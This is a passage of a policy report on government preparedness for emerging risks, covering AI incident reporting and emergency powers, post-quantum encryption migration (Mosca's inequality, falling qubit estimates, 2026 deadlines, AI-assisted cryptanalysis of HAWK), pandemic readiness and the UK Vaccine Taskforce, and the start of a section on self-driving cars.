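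An early report helps only if someone on duty can understand it. At any hour, that person may have to judge whether the incident is serious, reach an official with the power to act and get technical help. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one desk staffed at all times takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, and at least five once holidays are counted. That is more than a tenth of the staff CAISI can afford.

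California sends reports to an agency that already handles wildfires and earthquakes around the clock but does not specialise in frontier AI. The EU's AI Office has frontier AI specialists, but in the autumn it was still asking OpenAI for details of the Hugging Face breach.

Requiring incident reports has some value even when nobody can respond at once. Companies have to set up a way to notice and record incidents, and regulators can see patterns or punish a company that concealed something. These benefits build up over years. To prepare for a fast-moving emergency, a government would gain more from hiring a duty team than from cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to three.

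### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

Officials responding to an AI emergency may need to shut down data centres, seize a model or order a company to stop its research. People reasonably worry that a government would keep such powers afterwards. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. Congress can end an emergency early only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

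AI makes the problem harder because it may never be clear that the danger has passed. A stolen model, for example, remains dangerous as long as someone has a copy. Responding to an emergency might also give the government a powerful tool. Wasil and colleagues expect the government to take over advanced AI development in a severe crisis. Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that whoever controls the most advanced systems could use them to stay in power. They want checks that would prevent any one leader or faction from gaining sole control, whether in a company, a government or the world. They also suggest that citizens of established democracies might be safer if rival military powers jointly controlled the strongest AI.

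Ordinary emergency law has more modest safeguards. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, and much sooner if Parliament does not approve them. An AI law could copy these limits and add Adam Conner's conditions of disclosed reasons and court review. It could also define an emergency narrowly and have one body declare it and another use the powers.

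If an expiry date falls during a crisis, legislators can vote for an extension in a day when the need is obvious. At each vote, the government has to show that the danger continues. If the danger lasts for years, the government should deal with it through ordinary legislation.

Safeguards on emergency powers can also push governments to use other laws. British ministers did not use the 2004 Act during the COVID-19 pandemic and relied mainly on public health law, which let them impose restrictions before Parliament had voted. American officials' use of export law in June 2026 followed the same pattern. Limits on an AI emergency power will therefore protect people only if legislators also restrict the older powers that officials could use instead.

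## Replacing encryption before quantum computers arrive

Most secure traffic on the internet relies on public-key encryption, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if someone is listening. The common kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, use calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible for an ordinary computer to reverse. With RSA, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could recover them quickly. Quantum computers calculate with qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. Today's are much too small to break real keys, and nobody knows when a large enough one will exist.

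The danger begins before quantum computers arrive, because a foreign intelligence service can copy encrypted messages now and read them once it has one. *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* (Woollacott, 2026) describes this "harvest now, decrypt later" threat as a leading concern for security agencies. Governments also can't wait until encryption is broken to start replacing it. According to the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing*, a replacement for broken cryptography generally takes years to develop, whereas a programmer can patch a software bug once someone finds it.

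### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a simple test for whether an organisation has started in time. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems protecting long-term secrets need to change sooner than others. The test uses three lengths of time, all in years:

- x is how long the data must stay secret
- y is how long it takes to replace the encryption
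- z is how long it will be until a quantum computer can break the old encryption

An organisation that begins today sends its last message under the old encryption in y years. That message must stay secret for another x years, so until x + y years from now. The machine arrives after z years, and anyone who kept a copy can then read the message. The move is therefore already late if

x + y > z

Suppose that messages must stay secret for 10 years (x), replacing the encryption takes 8 years (y), and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 12 years (z). Then x + y is 18, six more than z. Messages sent in the first two years are safe, because they stop being sensitive before the machine arrives. Messages sent between year 2 and year 8 will still be sensitive when it arrives, and the organisation would have had to start six years ago to protect them all. If z is 20 instead,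 the organisation can wait two years before starting.

The replacement time can matter more than the forecast. If the organisation cuts y from 8 years to 2, it finishes just in time even when z is 12. This helps as much as a six-year delay in the quantum computer's arrival, and the organisation has some control over y but none over z. With y at 8 years, a better forecast would help only if it settled whether z is above or below 18, so experts' disagreement over whether the machine is 20 or 30 years away doesn't change what this organisation should do.

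Since z is uncertain, applying the test properly means estimating the probability that z is less than x + y. This probability differs between kinds of data because x does. A company's quarterly results may need protection for weeks, but the name of an intelligence source may need it for a lifetime. If x alone is greater than z, messages sent today are already exposed, however quickly the organisation replaces its encryption.

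Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, are mostly less urgent to replace. A forger cannot use a future quantum computer to deceive someone today, so x is close to zero and the replacement only has to be finished before the computer arrives. Equipment with a built-in signature key is an exception in practice, because y can be as long as the equipment's life.

### An open competition for the replacement

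In December 2016 NIST, the agency that now also houses CAISI, invited cryptographers around the world to propose post-quantum cryptographic methods, which should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. It accepted 69 proposals for the first round, published the designs in full so that other researchers could try to break them, and narrowed the field over several rounds.

In August 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its first three standards for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two computers establish a secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA uses different mathematics. According to technical guidance in the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Execution of the Migration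 to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), SLH-DSA signatures are larger and slower to produce, but agencies could fall back on them if someone found a general weakness in lattice methods.

The competition removed weak designs before anyone had to rely on them. One candidate, SIKE, had reached a late round when researchers broke it completely in 2022, in about an hour on a laptop. A closed process might have missed the flaw, and governments would then have spent years installing encryption that any competent attacker could break.

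Choosing the standards took almost eight years and was only the first part of the migration. Engineers then have to write the new methods into the protocols that computers use to communicate. For TLS, which protects most web traffic, the NCSC's *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography* forecast final standards around 2027. Manufacturers have to build products and get them certified. Each organisation has to find out where it uses encryption, which is often hard in systems that have grown for decades.

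Some encryption can be replaced quickly. Several popular browsers already use post-quantum key exchange with compatible websites, and most users never notice the update. But a sensor inside an industrial plant may lack the computing power for the new methods or have no way to receive updates, and an engineer may have to visit the site to replace it. The time a government needs to complete the switch therefore depends heavily on the equipment that takes longest to upgrade or replace.

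### The shrinking size of the machine

Researchers measure the size of the quantum computer needed to break encryption mainly in physical qubits, which are hardware components. Physical qubits are so error-prone that storing one reliable "logical" qubit takes hundreds of them.

| Estimate | Encryption | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA, 2,048-bit key | 20 million | 8 hours |
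| Gidney, 2025 | RSA, 2,048-bit key | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | Elliptic-curve, 256-bit key | Under 500,000 | Minutes |

The first two estimates, from *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) and *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025), assume the same hardware speed, layout and error rate of one per thousand operations. The twentyfold fall in physical qubits came entirely from better methods. Gidney replaced exact arithmetic with approximations, which reduced the number of logical qubits from about 6,200 to 1,400. A newer error-correcting code also stores each idle logical qubit in 430 physical qubits, about a third of what an active one needs. The 2025 method is slower, since each run takes 12 hours and the machine would need about nine runs to find the answer.

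Gidney saw no way to reduce the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware, but within about a year other researchers had changed them. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) lists a design with fewer than 100,000 qubits and another with as few as 10,000 qubits made from individual atoms. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives a figure of 22,593, using a type of qubit that suppresses one kind of error. Each design needs hardware that may be slower or harder to make, so the lower numbers don't make the machine a thousand times easier to build than in 2019.

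*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reduced the estimate for breaking elliptic-curve encryption nearly twentyfold. The result also affects how much an attacker could read. A machine that takes five days to break each RSA key could open about 70 a year, so its owner would have to choose targets carefully, whereas a machine that takes ten minutes per key could open more than 50,000.

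Existing quantum computers fall far short of Gidney's 2025 design. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the largest at about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and the design needs more than 800 times as many, all working together reliably. But mathematical advances can bring forward the date when quantum computers break current encryption, even without new hardware, so officials who watch only the hardware will miss some of the progress.

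They may also get less warning in future. Babbush and colleagues argue that researchers should stop publishing the details of improved attacks but keep publishing trustworthy estimates of the computing resources those attacks need. They withheld their own circuits and released a mathematical proof that the circuits exist and are as small as they said. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that an independent team openly published a construction needing similar resources about three months later, so withholding the circuits gained little time.

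### The 2026 deadlines and who pays for them

The Biden administration set a 2035 target for moving US federal systems to post-quantum cryptography. On June 22, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, which set earlier deadlines for the most important civilian systems. These systems must use post-quantum methods to establish keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. The Office of Management and Budget kept the 2035 target for other civilian systems. National-security systems follow separate rules.

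| Country | Priority systems | All systems |
|---|---|---|
| United States (civilian agencies) | 2030 for keys, 2031 for signatures | 2035 |
| United Kingdom | 2031, after an inventory and a plan by 2028 | 2035 |
| Canada | 2031 | 2035 |
| Australia | 2030 | 2030 |

The Canadian and Australian dates come from GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, which also lists China as working on its own algorithms. Britain kept its existing dates in 2026. On December 2 the NCSC asked organisations with valuable data to act urgently and finish their highest-priority work by January 1, 2031. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* notes that this deadline was already in the NCSC's guidance.

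Trump's order cites the harvesting threat but does not mention the falling estimates, so it is unclear how much those estimates influenced the new dates. Gidney did not expect a large enough machine by 2030 but had supported NIST's draft plan to phase out vulnerable methods after 2030 and ban them after 2035, explaining, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

Mosca's test shows what the earlier dates achieve. If information must stay secret for ten years and every agency meets its deadline, a priority system could send its last vulnerable message at the end of 2030, and that message would have to stay secret until the end of 2040. The OMB thinks a code-breaking machine may come "in the coming decade". If one arrived at the end of 2036, it would expose about four years of messages from priority systems, those sent from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. Under the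 old 2035 date, it would expose about nine years of messages. In this case, the order would cut the exposure by more than half but would come too late to prevent it entirely.

Compliance is far from certain because the order provides no money and applies "subject to the availability of appropriations". In 2024 the Biden administration estimated that replacing encryption in federal systems would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national-security systems. The OMB tells agencies to save money by making the change during hardware and software upgrades they already plan. This makes sense for equipment due for replacement before 2030, but an agency that must replace a working system early will need extra funds.

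Companies will pay for much of the rest. The order directs officials to propose a rule that would require federal contractors to meet the new standards by the end of 2030, and contractors will probably pass on some of the cost in their prices. In Britain, the NCSC warns that the total cost "could be significant" and tells organisations to budget for it. The NCSC's dates are guidance, so a company can ignore them unless its regulator adopts them. Small firms that use ordinary browsers and phones should get most of the new encryption through routine updates.

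Ten years after NIST opened its competition, American agencies still have most of the replacement work ahead of them. OMB scheduled inventories and planning for 2026 and 2027, pilots and the first migrations for 2027 and 2028, and the priority systems for 2028 to 2030. Agencies had 30 days to name a lead official and 120 days, from June 24 to October 22, to submit a plan. Dille (2026), in *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*, reported NIST's roadmap on October 27, five days after the plans were due. The roadmap should still help, because agencies are supposed to keep revising their plans, and Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, describes it as a guide to prioritizing the most sensitive systems.

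### What AI found in 2026

Progress in quantum computing is bringing closer a machine that could break current encryption. In 2026, researchers using AI also found mathematical weaknesses in encryption, some of which an ordinary computer can exploit.

The clearest case is HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering adding to its 2024 standards. An international team including Léo Ducas had designed it to resist quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It had survived two years of expert review. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that the company's Mythos Preview model had developed with one researcher, who was not an expert in lattice cryptography. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

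The model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but nobody had found a usable one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the symmetry reduced the expected work of an attack from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, and short keys were one of its main attractions. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

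Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack does not work on the three standards or on lattice methods in general. NIST runs a competition to find such flaws early. The concern is the speed and price of the search, since a hostile government could run the same search on other methods and keep the results secret.

Anthropic also reported a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard method for encrypting data once two computers share a key. The attack works on only seven of the full method's ten scrambling rounds and requires an impossible amount of data, so it endangers no real system. The model developed the idea in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. If AI produces many more such results, there may be too few experts to check them.

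The findings at the end of the year are harder to assess. On November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the new standards that would need a quantum computer to carry out. Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reports that the NCSC concluded the attack did not threaten the standards and that organisations should keep to their timetables.

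Two days later the NSA warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. On December 3 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed a new and valid discovery, separate from Anthropic's November research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved a quantum computer. He referred questions about who had made the discovery, and why its details were not public, to the NSA.

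Outsiders therefore can't tell how serious the discovery is. If an ordinary computer can exploit it, z no longer depends on quantum computers for the affected algorithms. If the flaw were instead in one of the new standards, organisations would have to choose another replacement and y would start again.

Both dangers make cryptographic agility, the ability to change a system's encryption easily, more valuable. The NCSC's December blog post *Cryptographic agility* urges organisations to adopt it because cryptography is developing faster than they are used to. For example, a programmer can put the choice of algorithm in a settings file so that an administrator can change it without waiting for a new version of the program. An organisation can also combine an old and a new method so that an attacker has to break both. This gives some protection against a hidden flaw in the new method, but it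 adds complexity, and the OMB regards it as a stopgap.

### The year 2000 problem

Governments have replaced faulty technology on this scale before, but with a known deadline. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so on January 1, 2000 they could have treated the new year as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business would spend about $100 billion on repairs, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. Few serious failures followed. A US spy-satellite system lost data for a few days, and a British laboratory gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Critics still argue that much of the money was wasted, because countries such as Italy prepared less and also had few problems. But those countries benefited from repairs that international software companies had already made. The fixed date made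 the work easier to organise because managers could not argue that the problem was still years away. By the first week of January, everyone could see whether the repairs had worked. By contrast, governments may not find out when a quantum computer can break their encryption, because a rival that could read their messages would have a strong reason to hide it.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

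Governments face a similar timing problem with AI. The arrival date is unknown, preparation takes years, and a better method can change the forecast without new hardware. In both cases, some harm is irreversible by the time the danger is obvious, because nobody can recall a copied message or stolen model weights. Mosca's reasoning also applies to AI institutions, which take time to set up.

But officials replacing encryption know what they are replacing it with. NIST could publish a candidate, let cryptographers attack it for years and reject it if they broke it. An agency can count how many of its systems have moved to the new standard. Nobody can yet do the same for the control of highly capable AI. AISI's November primer found no reliable proof that current safeguards will work on more powerful systems, and a ministry cannot set a 2030 deadline for installing a safeguard that does not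 exist. It can fund research and test the safeguards that are available, but it does not know how long a solution will take, so in Mosca's terms y is unknown as well as z.

The threat from quantum computers is also better defined than the threat from AI. A machine either can or can't break a 2,048-bit RSA key in a useful time, whereas forecasters disagree about what counts as AGI. And a government can protect its own files without the cooperation of whoever builds the quantum computer, but to reduce the danger from a frontier model, it usually needs something from the developer, such as access for testing, better safeguards or a delay.

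Acting too early also does less harm with encryption than with AI regulation. If no large quantum computer appears before 2060, agencies that finish replacing their encryption in 2035 will have spent money sooner than necessary, but they will also have an inventory of their systems and newer equipment, both of which improve ordinary security. A strict AI law that turns out to be premature could keep useful products off the market for years. The case for starting early is therefore weaker for AI regulation, though it applies fairly well to AI measures that are useful on any timeline, such as training testers and securing computer systems.

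## Preparing for pandemics: agencies, stockpiles and the Vaccine Taskforce

A government has to pay for pandemic readiness every year, including the many years without a pandemic, whereas it has to replace its old encryption only once. Another pandemic is certain to come, but nobody knows when. Between 2002 and 2016, SARS, bird flu, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika all alarmed health officials. Only swine flu became a pandemic, and it was milder than many had feared.

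### Money before and after an outbreak

Legislators tend to approve large sums during an outbreak and lose interest as it fades. In February 2016 President Obama asked Congress for $1.9 billion to fight Zika. Congress took until late September to approve $1.1 billion, and in the meantime officials used more than $500 million left over from the Ebola response. In March 2022 the White House asked for another $22.5 billion for Covid vaccines, tests and treatments, and Congress provided none of it.

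Project BioShield was an attempt to escape this cycle. Congress created it in 2004 to buy drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks. These products have no ordinary customers, so Congress set aside $5.593 billion in advance to cover ten years. Kadlec writes in *Renewing the Project BioShield Act* that the aim was to guarantee companies a market.

BioShield mostly paid on delivery, which left small companies to finance years of trials themselves. In December 2006 the government cancelled an $877 million contract with VaxGen, a small firm that had fallen behind on an anthrax vaccine. The same month, Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays for the later stages of development and manages BioShield's purchases.

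Later Congresses cancelled or moved $2.291 billion of BioShield's advance funding, more than a third of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. Some of the money still went to related work, such as preparing for pandemic flu. When the ten years ended, BioShield went back to annual budgets. According to ASPR, the federal preparedness office, Congress had authorised $2.8 billion for 2014–2018, or $560 million a year. It provided less than half of that annual amount in the first year.

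| Fiscal year | BioShield purchases | BARDA development |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2013 | About $330 million a year, after the cuts and transfers | Partly money moved from BioShield |
| 2014 | $255 million | $415 million |
| 2016 | $510 million | $512 million |
| 2019 | $735 million | $562 million |
| 2023 | $820 million | $950 million |

BioShield's regular budget more than tripled between 2014 and 2023, without adjusting for inflation, and most of the growth came before Covid. Emergency funding swung most sharply, and the US health department (HHS) leaves it out of its multi-year budget plans. So funding does rise and fall with crises, but a programme with its own agency and budget line can keep growing between them.

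Neglect harms stockpiles more because their contents expire. The US distributed about 85 million N95 masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. In early 2020 the stockpile had around 12 million. It had once held some 20 million doses of a smallpox vaccine that also works against mpox, but most of them expired. When mpox spread in May 2022, the stockpile had about 2,400 usable doses, and more than a million others were still in Denmark.

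### Do voters reward preparation?

One explanation for the neglect is that politicians gain no votes by preparing. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this explanation with data on the 3,141 US counties, excluding Alaska, which does not report votes by county. For each presidential election from 1988 to 2004, they combined the vote with records of disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness over the previous three years. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness included flood defences and earthquake planning.

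They then estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with each kind of spending. Their model controlled for damage, the party's previous result in the county, national swings and lasting differences between counties, so it relied on changes within each county over time.

Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.77 percentage points to the party's share of the vote in a county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not shared benefits such as clearing debris. Preparedness projects that began and finished within one presidential term won no votes either, so preparedness did not fail to win votes simply because a later president got the credit.

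Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of preparedness spending. A 1% increase over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million. The increase cost about $6.7 million, so each extra dollar saved $7.37 in a single cycle. The projects continue to prevent damage in later cycles. With 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear, each cycle's saving is worth about two-thirds of the previous one, and the total comes to about $15 per dollar.

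The $15 figure is imprecise. The study's margin of error puts the single-cycle saving between about $1.60 and $13. The figure is also an average, so the next project may be less valuable than those already built. It covers floods, storms and earthquakes, and does not apply directly to vaccines or AI. Still, the government was spending about $16 on relief for every dollar on preparedness, and even at the low end of the range, more preparation would probably have paid for itself.

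Public concern can also fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The polls asked slightly different questions, but that is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

Later research suggests that voters do want preparation. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the opposite. Prevention remained more popular after people read arguments for relief, and most Republicans and people with little trust in government also preferred it. Ballot measures to fund prevention passed as often as other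 measures.

The two studies measured different things. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) points out that Healy and Malhotra inferred what voters wanted from how they voted, without asking their opinions. A voter may favour flood defences but never learn that the president paid for any. In the newer study, people read what an imaginary governor had spent and then judged the governor. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than about prevention, which would give legislators little reason to publicise prevention.

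If lack of information is the problem, visible preparation should win votes, and limited evidence suggests that it can. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the preparations. Between 1996 and 2000 the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to them in the counties with these communities than elsewhere, although Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other causes. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where people credited it with limiting the damage.

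### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

The official Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report in July 2024 that the UK had been ill prepared for a pandemic. Before 2020, many people in Britain and abroad had thought it was among the best prepared countries. By the end of 2023 there had been more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid in the UK, and the Inquiry thought better preparation might have avoided some of the human and financial cost, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

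When Covid-19 arrived, Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. It assumed that the virus would spread whatever the government did, so it concentrated on coping with illness and deaths. The government had no detailed plan for mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or lockdowns. The stockpile of protective equipment was also designed for flu and contained no gowns. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026) describes how the resulting scramble for equipment left frontline workers without enough protection and wasted billions of pounds.

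Responsibility for pandemic preparedness was spread across so many committees, agencies and departments that the Inquiry called the system labyrinthine. The health department was in charge of planning, even though a pandemic also closes schools, borders and businesses. Diamond and Luthra's argument about Whitehall applies here too, since the health department could not direct other departments of equal rank.

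Officials had rehearsed for a pandemic but had not acted on much of what they learned. Exercise Cygnus, a three-day flu simulation in October 2016, involved more than 900 people and produced 22 lessons. By June 2020 officials had fully dealt with eight of them. Exercise Alice, a smaller simulation that year, involved the coronavirus MERS and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. Preparations for leaving the EU without a deal later took staff away from pandemic work.

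The Inquiry made ten recommendations:

- a simpler structure, with one ministerial committee and one group of senior officials
- Cabinet Office leadership in emergencies that affect the whole country
- risk assessments that consider a range of scenarios
- one UK-wide emergency strategy, reviewed regularly
- better plans for data and research in a pandemic
- a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years
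- prompt publication of each exercise's lessons and what officials will do about them
- regular public reports on preparedness
- outside "red teams" to challenge official plans
- an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness and check it

The government replied in January 2025, within the six months Hallett had set. It broadly agreed with the report but did not accept the recommendation for an independent body, which Hallett considered the most important, according to *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025). Its June 2025 update listed the recommendation on public reports as closed (UK Government, 2025). That autumn the government ran Exercise Pegasus, the first national pandemic exercise in nearly a decade.

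The government also tracks its promises to the Inquiry on a public dashboard. This makes it harder to forget them quietly, as happened after Cygnus. But without the independent body, ministers and officials still judge their own progress, and they will have less reason to be strict as memories of Covid fade.

### How the Vaccine Taskforce worked

The government struggled to buy gowns but did very well at buying vaccines. Patrick Vallance, then its chief scientific adviser, thought vaccine buying needed a dedicated team outside the health department. The Vaccine Taskforce started in April 2020 as a temporary unit in the business department, and Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, became its unpaid chair in May. The fullest inside account is her *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (Bingham, 2025), in which she also defends her own decisions.

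Bingham accepted the job on several conditions, including a direct reporting line to the Prime Minister, a dedicated budget and a six-month term. She dealt with the Prime Minister only occasionally and spoke to the Business Secretary most weeks, so the reporting line probably mattered more for the authority it gave her with other departments. Her successor, Clive Dix, never received a letter of appointment, had less cooperation and resigned.

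The taskforce could not commit public money by itself. A decision on a vaccine went through four steps:

1. Industry experts examined the vaccine's data and the company's ability to manufacture it.
2. The taskforce negotiated outline terms, and officials wrote a business case, often more than 100 pages long.
3. The department's top official approved the case.
4. Four ministers, from the business department, the health department, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, met at short notice to decide.

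Because the main ministers met together, a deal did not have to wait for each department in turn. In July 2020 Pfizer and its partner BioNTech warned that the US government might requisition their vaccine, and gave Britain 24 hours to agree legal protection for the companies. The taskforce met the deadline because officials had already worked out the possible liabilities. The Treasury did not approve a budget, of up to £5.2 billion, until September. Bingham considered this too slow, but the taskforce could negotiate in the meantime.

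The taskforce's main problem was that most vaccines fail. Experts told Bingham that a candidate already in human trials had about a 15% chance of working, and an earlier-stage one 10% or less. If seven candidates each had a 15% chance and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would work was

1 − 0.85<sup>7</sup> ≈ 68%

The real chance was probably lower, because some candidates were at an earlier stage and similar vaccines could fail for the same reason. To reduce that risk, the taskforce chose seven of about 190 candidates, spread across four technologies.

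| Vaccine | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | Approved December 2, 2020 |
| Oxford/AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Approved December 30, 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | Approved January 2021; deliveries began that spring |
| Janssen | Viral vector | Approved May 2021; not used in Britain |
| Novavax | Protein | Approved February 2022, after manufacturing problems |
| Valneva | Whole virus | The government cancelled its order in 2021; approved in 2022 |
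| GSK/Sanofi | Protein | Redesigned after mistakes; approved December 2022 |

The table shows why it made sense to buy several vaccines. The taskforce had regarded GSK and Sanofi, the two largest vaccine companies, as a reliable fallback if the newer technologies failed, but their vaccine was the last to receive approval.

The government bought vaccines before anyone knew which would work. By December 8, 2020, it had agreed to pay £914 million upfront in five contracts, and it would have lost much of that money if the vaccines had failed. On that day Britain became the first Western country to start vaccinating. Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* cites a study estimating that Covid vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England and more than 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023. The taskforce can't take credit for all of those lives, because without it Britain would still have obtained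 vaccines, though later and in smaller quantities.

Protective equipment and vaccines were both urgent purchases, so speed alone doesn't explain the difference in results. The taskforce had specialists who could tell a credible supplier from a poor one. For example, it decided against a large early order from Moderna after concluding that significant deliveries would not arrive before mid-2021.

### What happened to the taskforce's capacity

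The Prime Minister had also asked the taskforce to make Britain more resilient to future pandemics, and Bingham thinks it fell short on this. A planned national vaccine manufacturing centre was still unbuilt when Covid arrived, three years after experts proposed it. The government added £150 million to speed up construction and enlarge the centre, then sold it to Catalent, an American company, which paused work in November 2022 with the building unfinished. A register of more than 500,000 volunteers for vaccine trials closed that year. Plans for a large British factory for antibody drugs did not go ahead.

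Cancelling the Valneva order may have done longer-lasting damage. Ministers ended the contract about three weeks before trial results showed the vaccine worked. The government could have withdrawn by paying the company's costs so far, but it alleged a breach, which would have let it avoid paying. Bingham believes companies will be warier of helping Britain in the next emergency.

The government kept some of the taskforce's capability. The UK Health Security Agency (2025) says it has taken over the expertise of several organisations, including the taskforce, and Moderna has since agreed to make mRNA vaccines in Britain. But Bingham says officials removed the industry experts who had made the taskforce effective. Hallett shares part of this concern, and in April 2026 she recommended a permanent panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee preparedness. She also warned that Britain must not let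 its capability "wither".

### What the taskforce inherited, and what AI lacks

The taskforce had a strategy and a team within about six weeks of Bingham's appointment, but the science behind its vaccines was decades old. Researchers had worked on mRNA for years, partly in the hope of treating cancer. Work on SARS and MERS had shown them which part of a coronavirus to target, so Oxford's scientists could design their vaccine in just over two weeks in January 2020. That February, before the taskforce existed, an industry group that had formed after Ebola brought together nearly 40 companies, universities and charities to help manufacture the Oxford vaccine. Britain also had a respected medicines regulator and a health service whose records made it easier to run trials.

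Manufacturing was much weaker. Britain had no factory for mRNA vaccines and relied on Pfizer's in Belgium. The taskforce improvised by lending equipment meant for the unbuilt centre to a private company and buying a plant that made animal vaccines. Money could shorten the lead time for factories from years to months, but it could not have shortened decades of research in the same way.

The Cabinet Office cites the Vaccine Taskforce as a model for the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, and some of the earlier taskforce's methods should transfer well. A government could recruit outside specialists for a fixed term, let a few ministers approve spending quickly, and pay for several approaches before it knows which will work. The last method would suit AI safety research.

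But a trial can show whether a vaccine works. Pfizer and BioNTech tested theirs in a trial with more than 40,000 volunteers, and the results showed how many cases it prevented. AI safety has no comparable trial, so a taskforce could fund seven methods and still not know which had succeeded. The vaccine companies also wanted the money, trials and legal protection that the government was offering. An AI company has less reason to cooperate if the government wants it to delay a profitable model.

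AI taskforces would therefore do better with narrower goals, such as building a secure facility for testing dangerous models or fixing the worst software flaws in hospitals. These goals have recognisable end points, and specialists already know much of what the work involves. For the wider problem, Bingham's view of pandemics may be a better guide than the taskforce she led. She argues that a competent government would not need taskforces, because it would keep its expertise and its relationships with industry between emergencies.

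## Self-driving cars in Britain: preparing for a technology later than forecast

For self-driving cars, Britain has roughly followed Bingham's advice to keep expertise in government. In 2015 the transport and business departments set up a joint unit, the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), which has since worked under seven prime ministers. For most of that time Britain had no commercial self-driving service. In 2017 ministers wanted cars with no human operator on the road by 2021, but London's first self-driving taxi service did not open until September 2026, and each car still has a licensed driver behind the wheel.

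### Public money and a missed date

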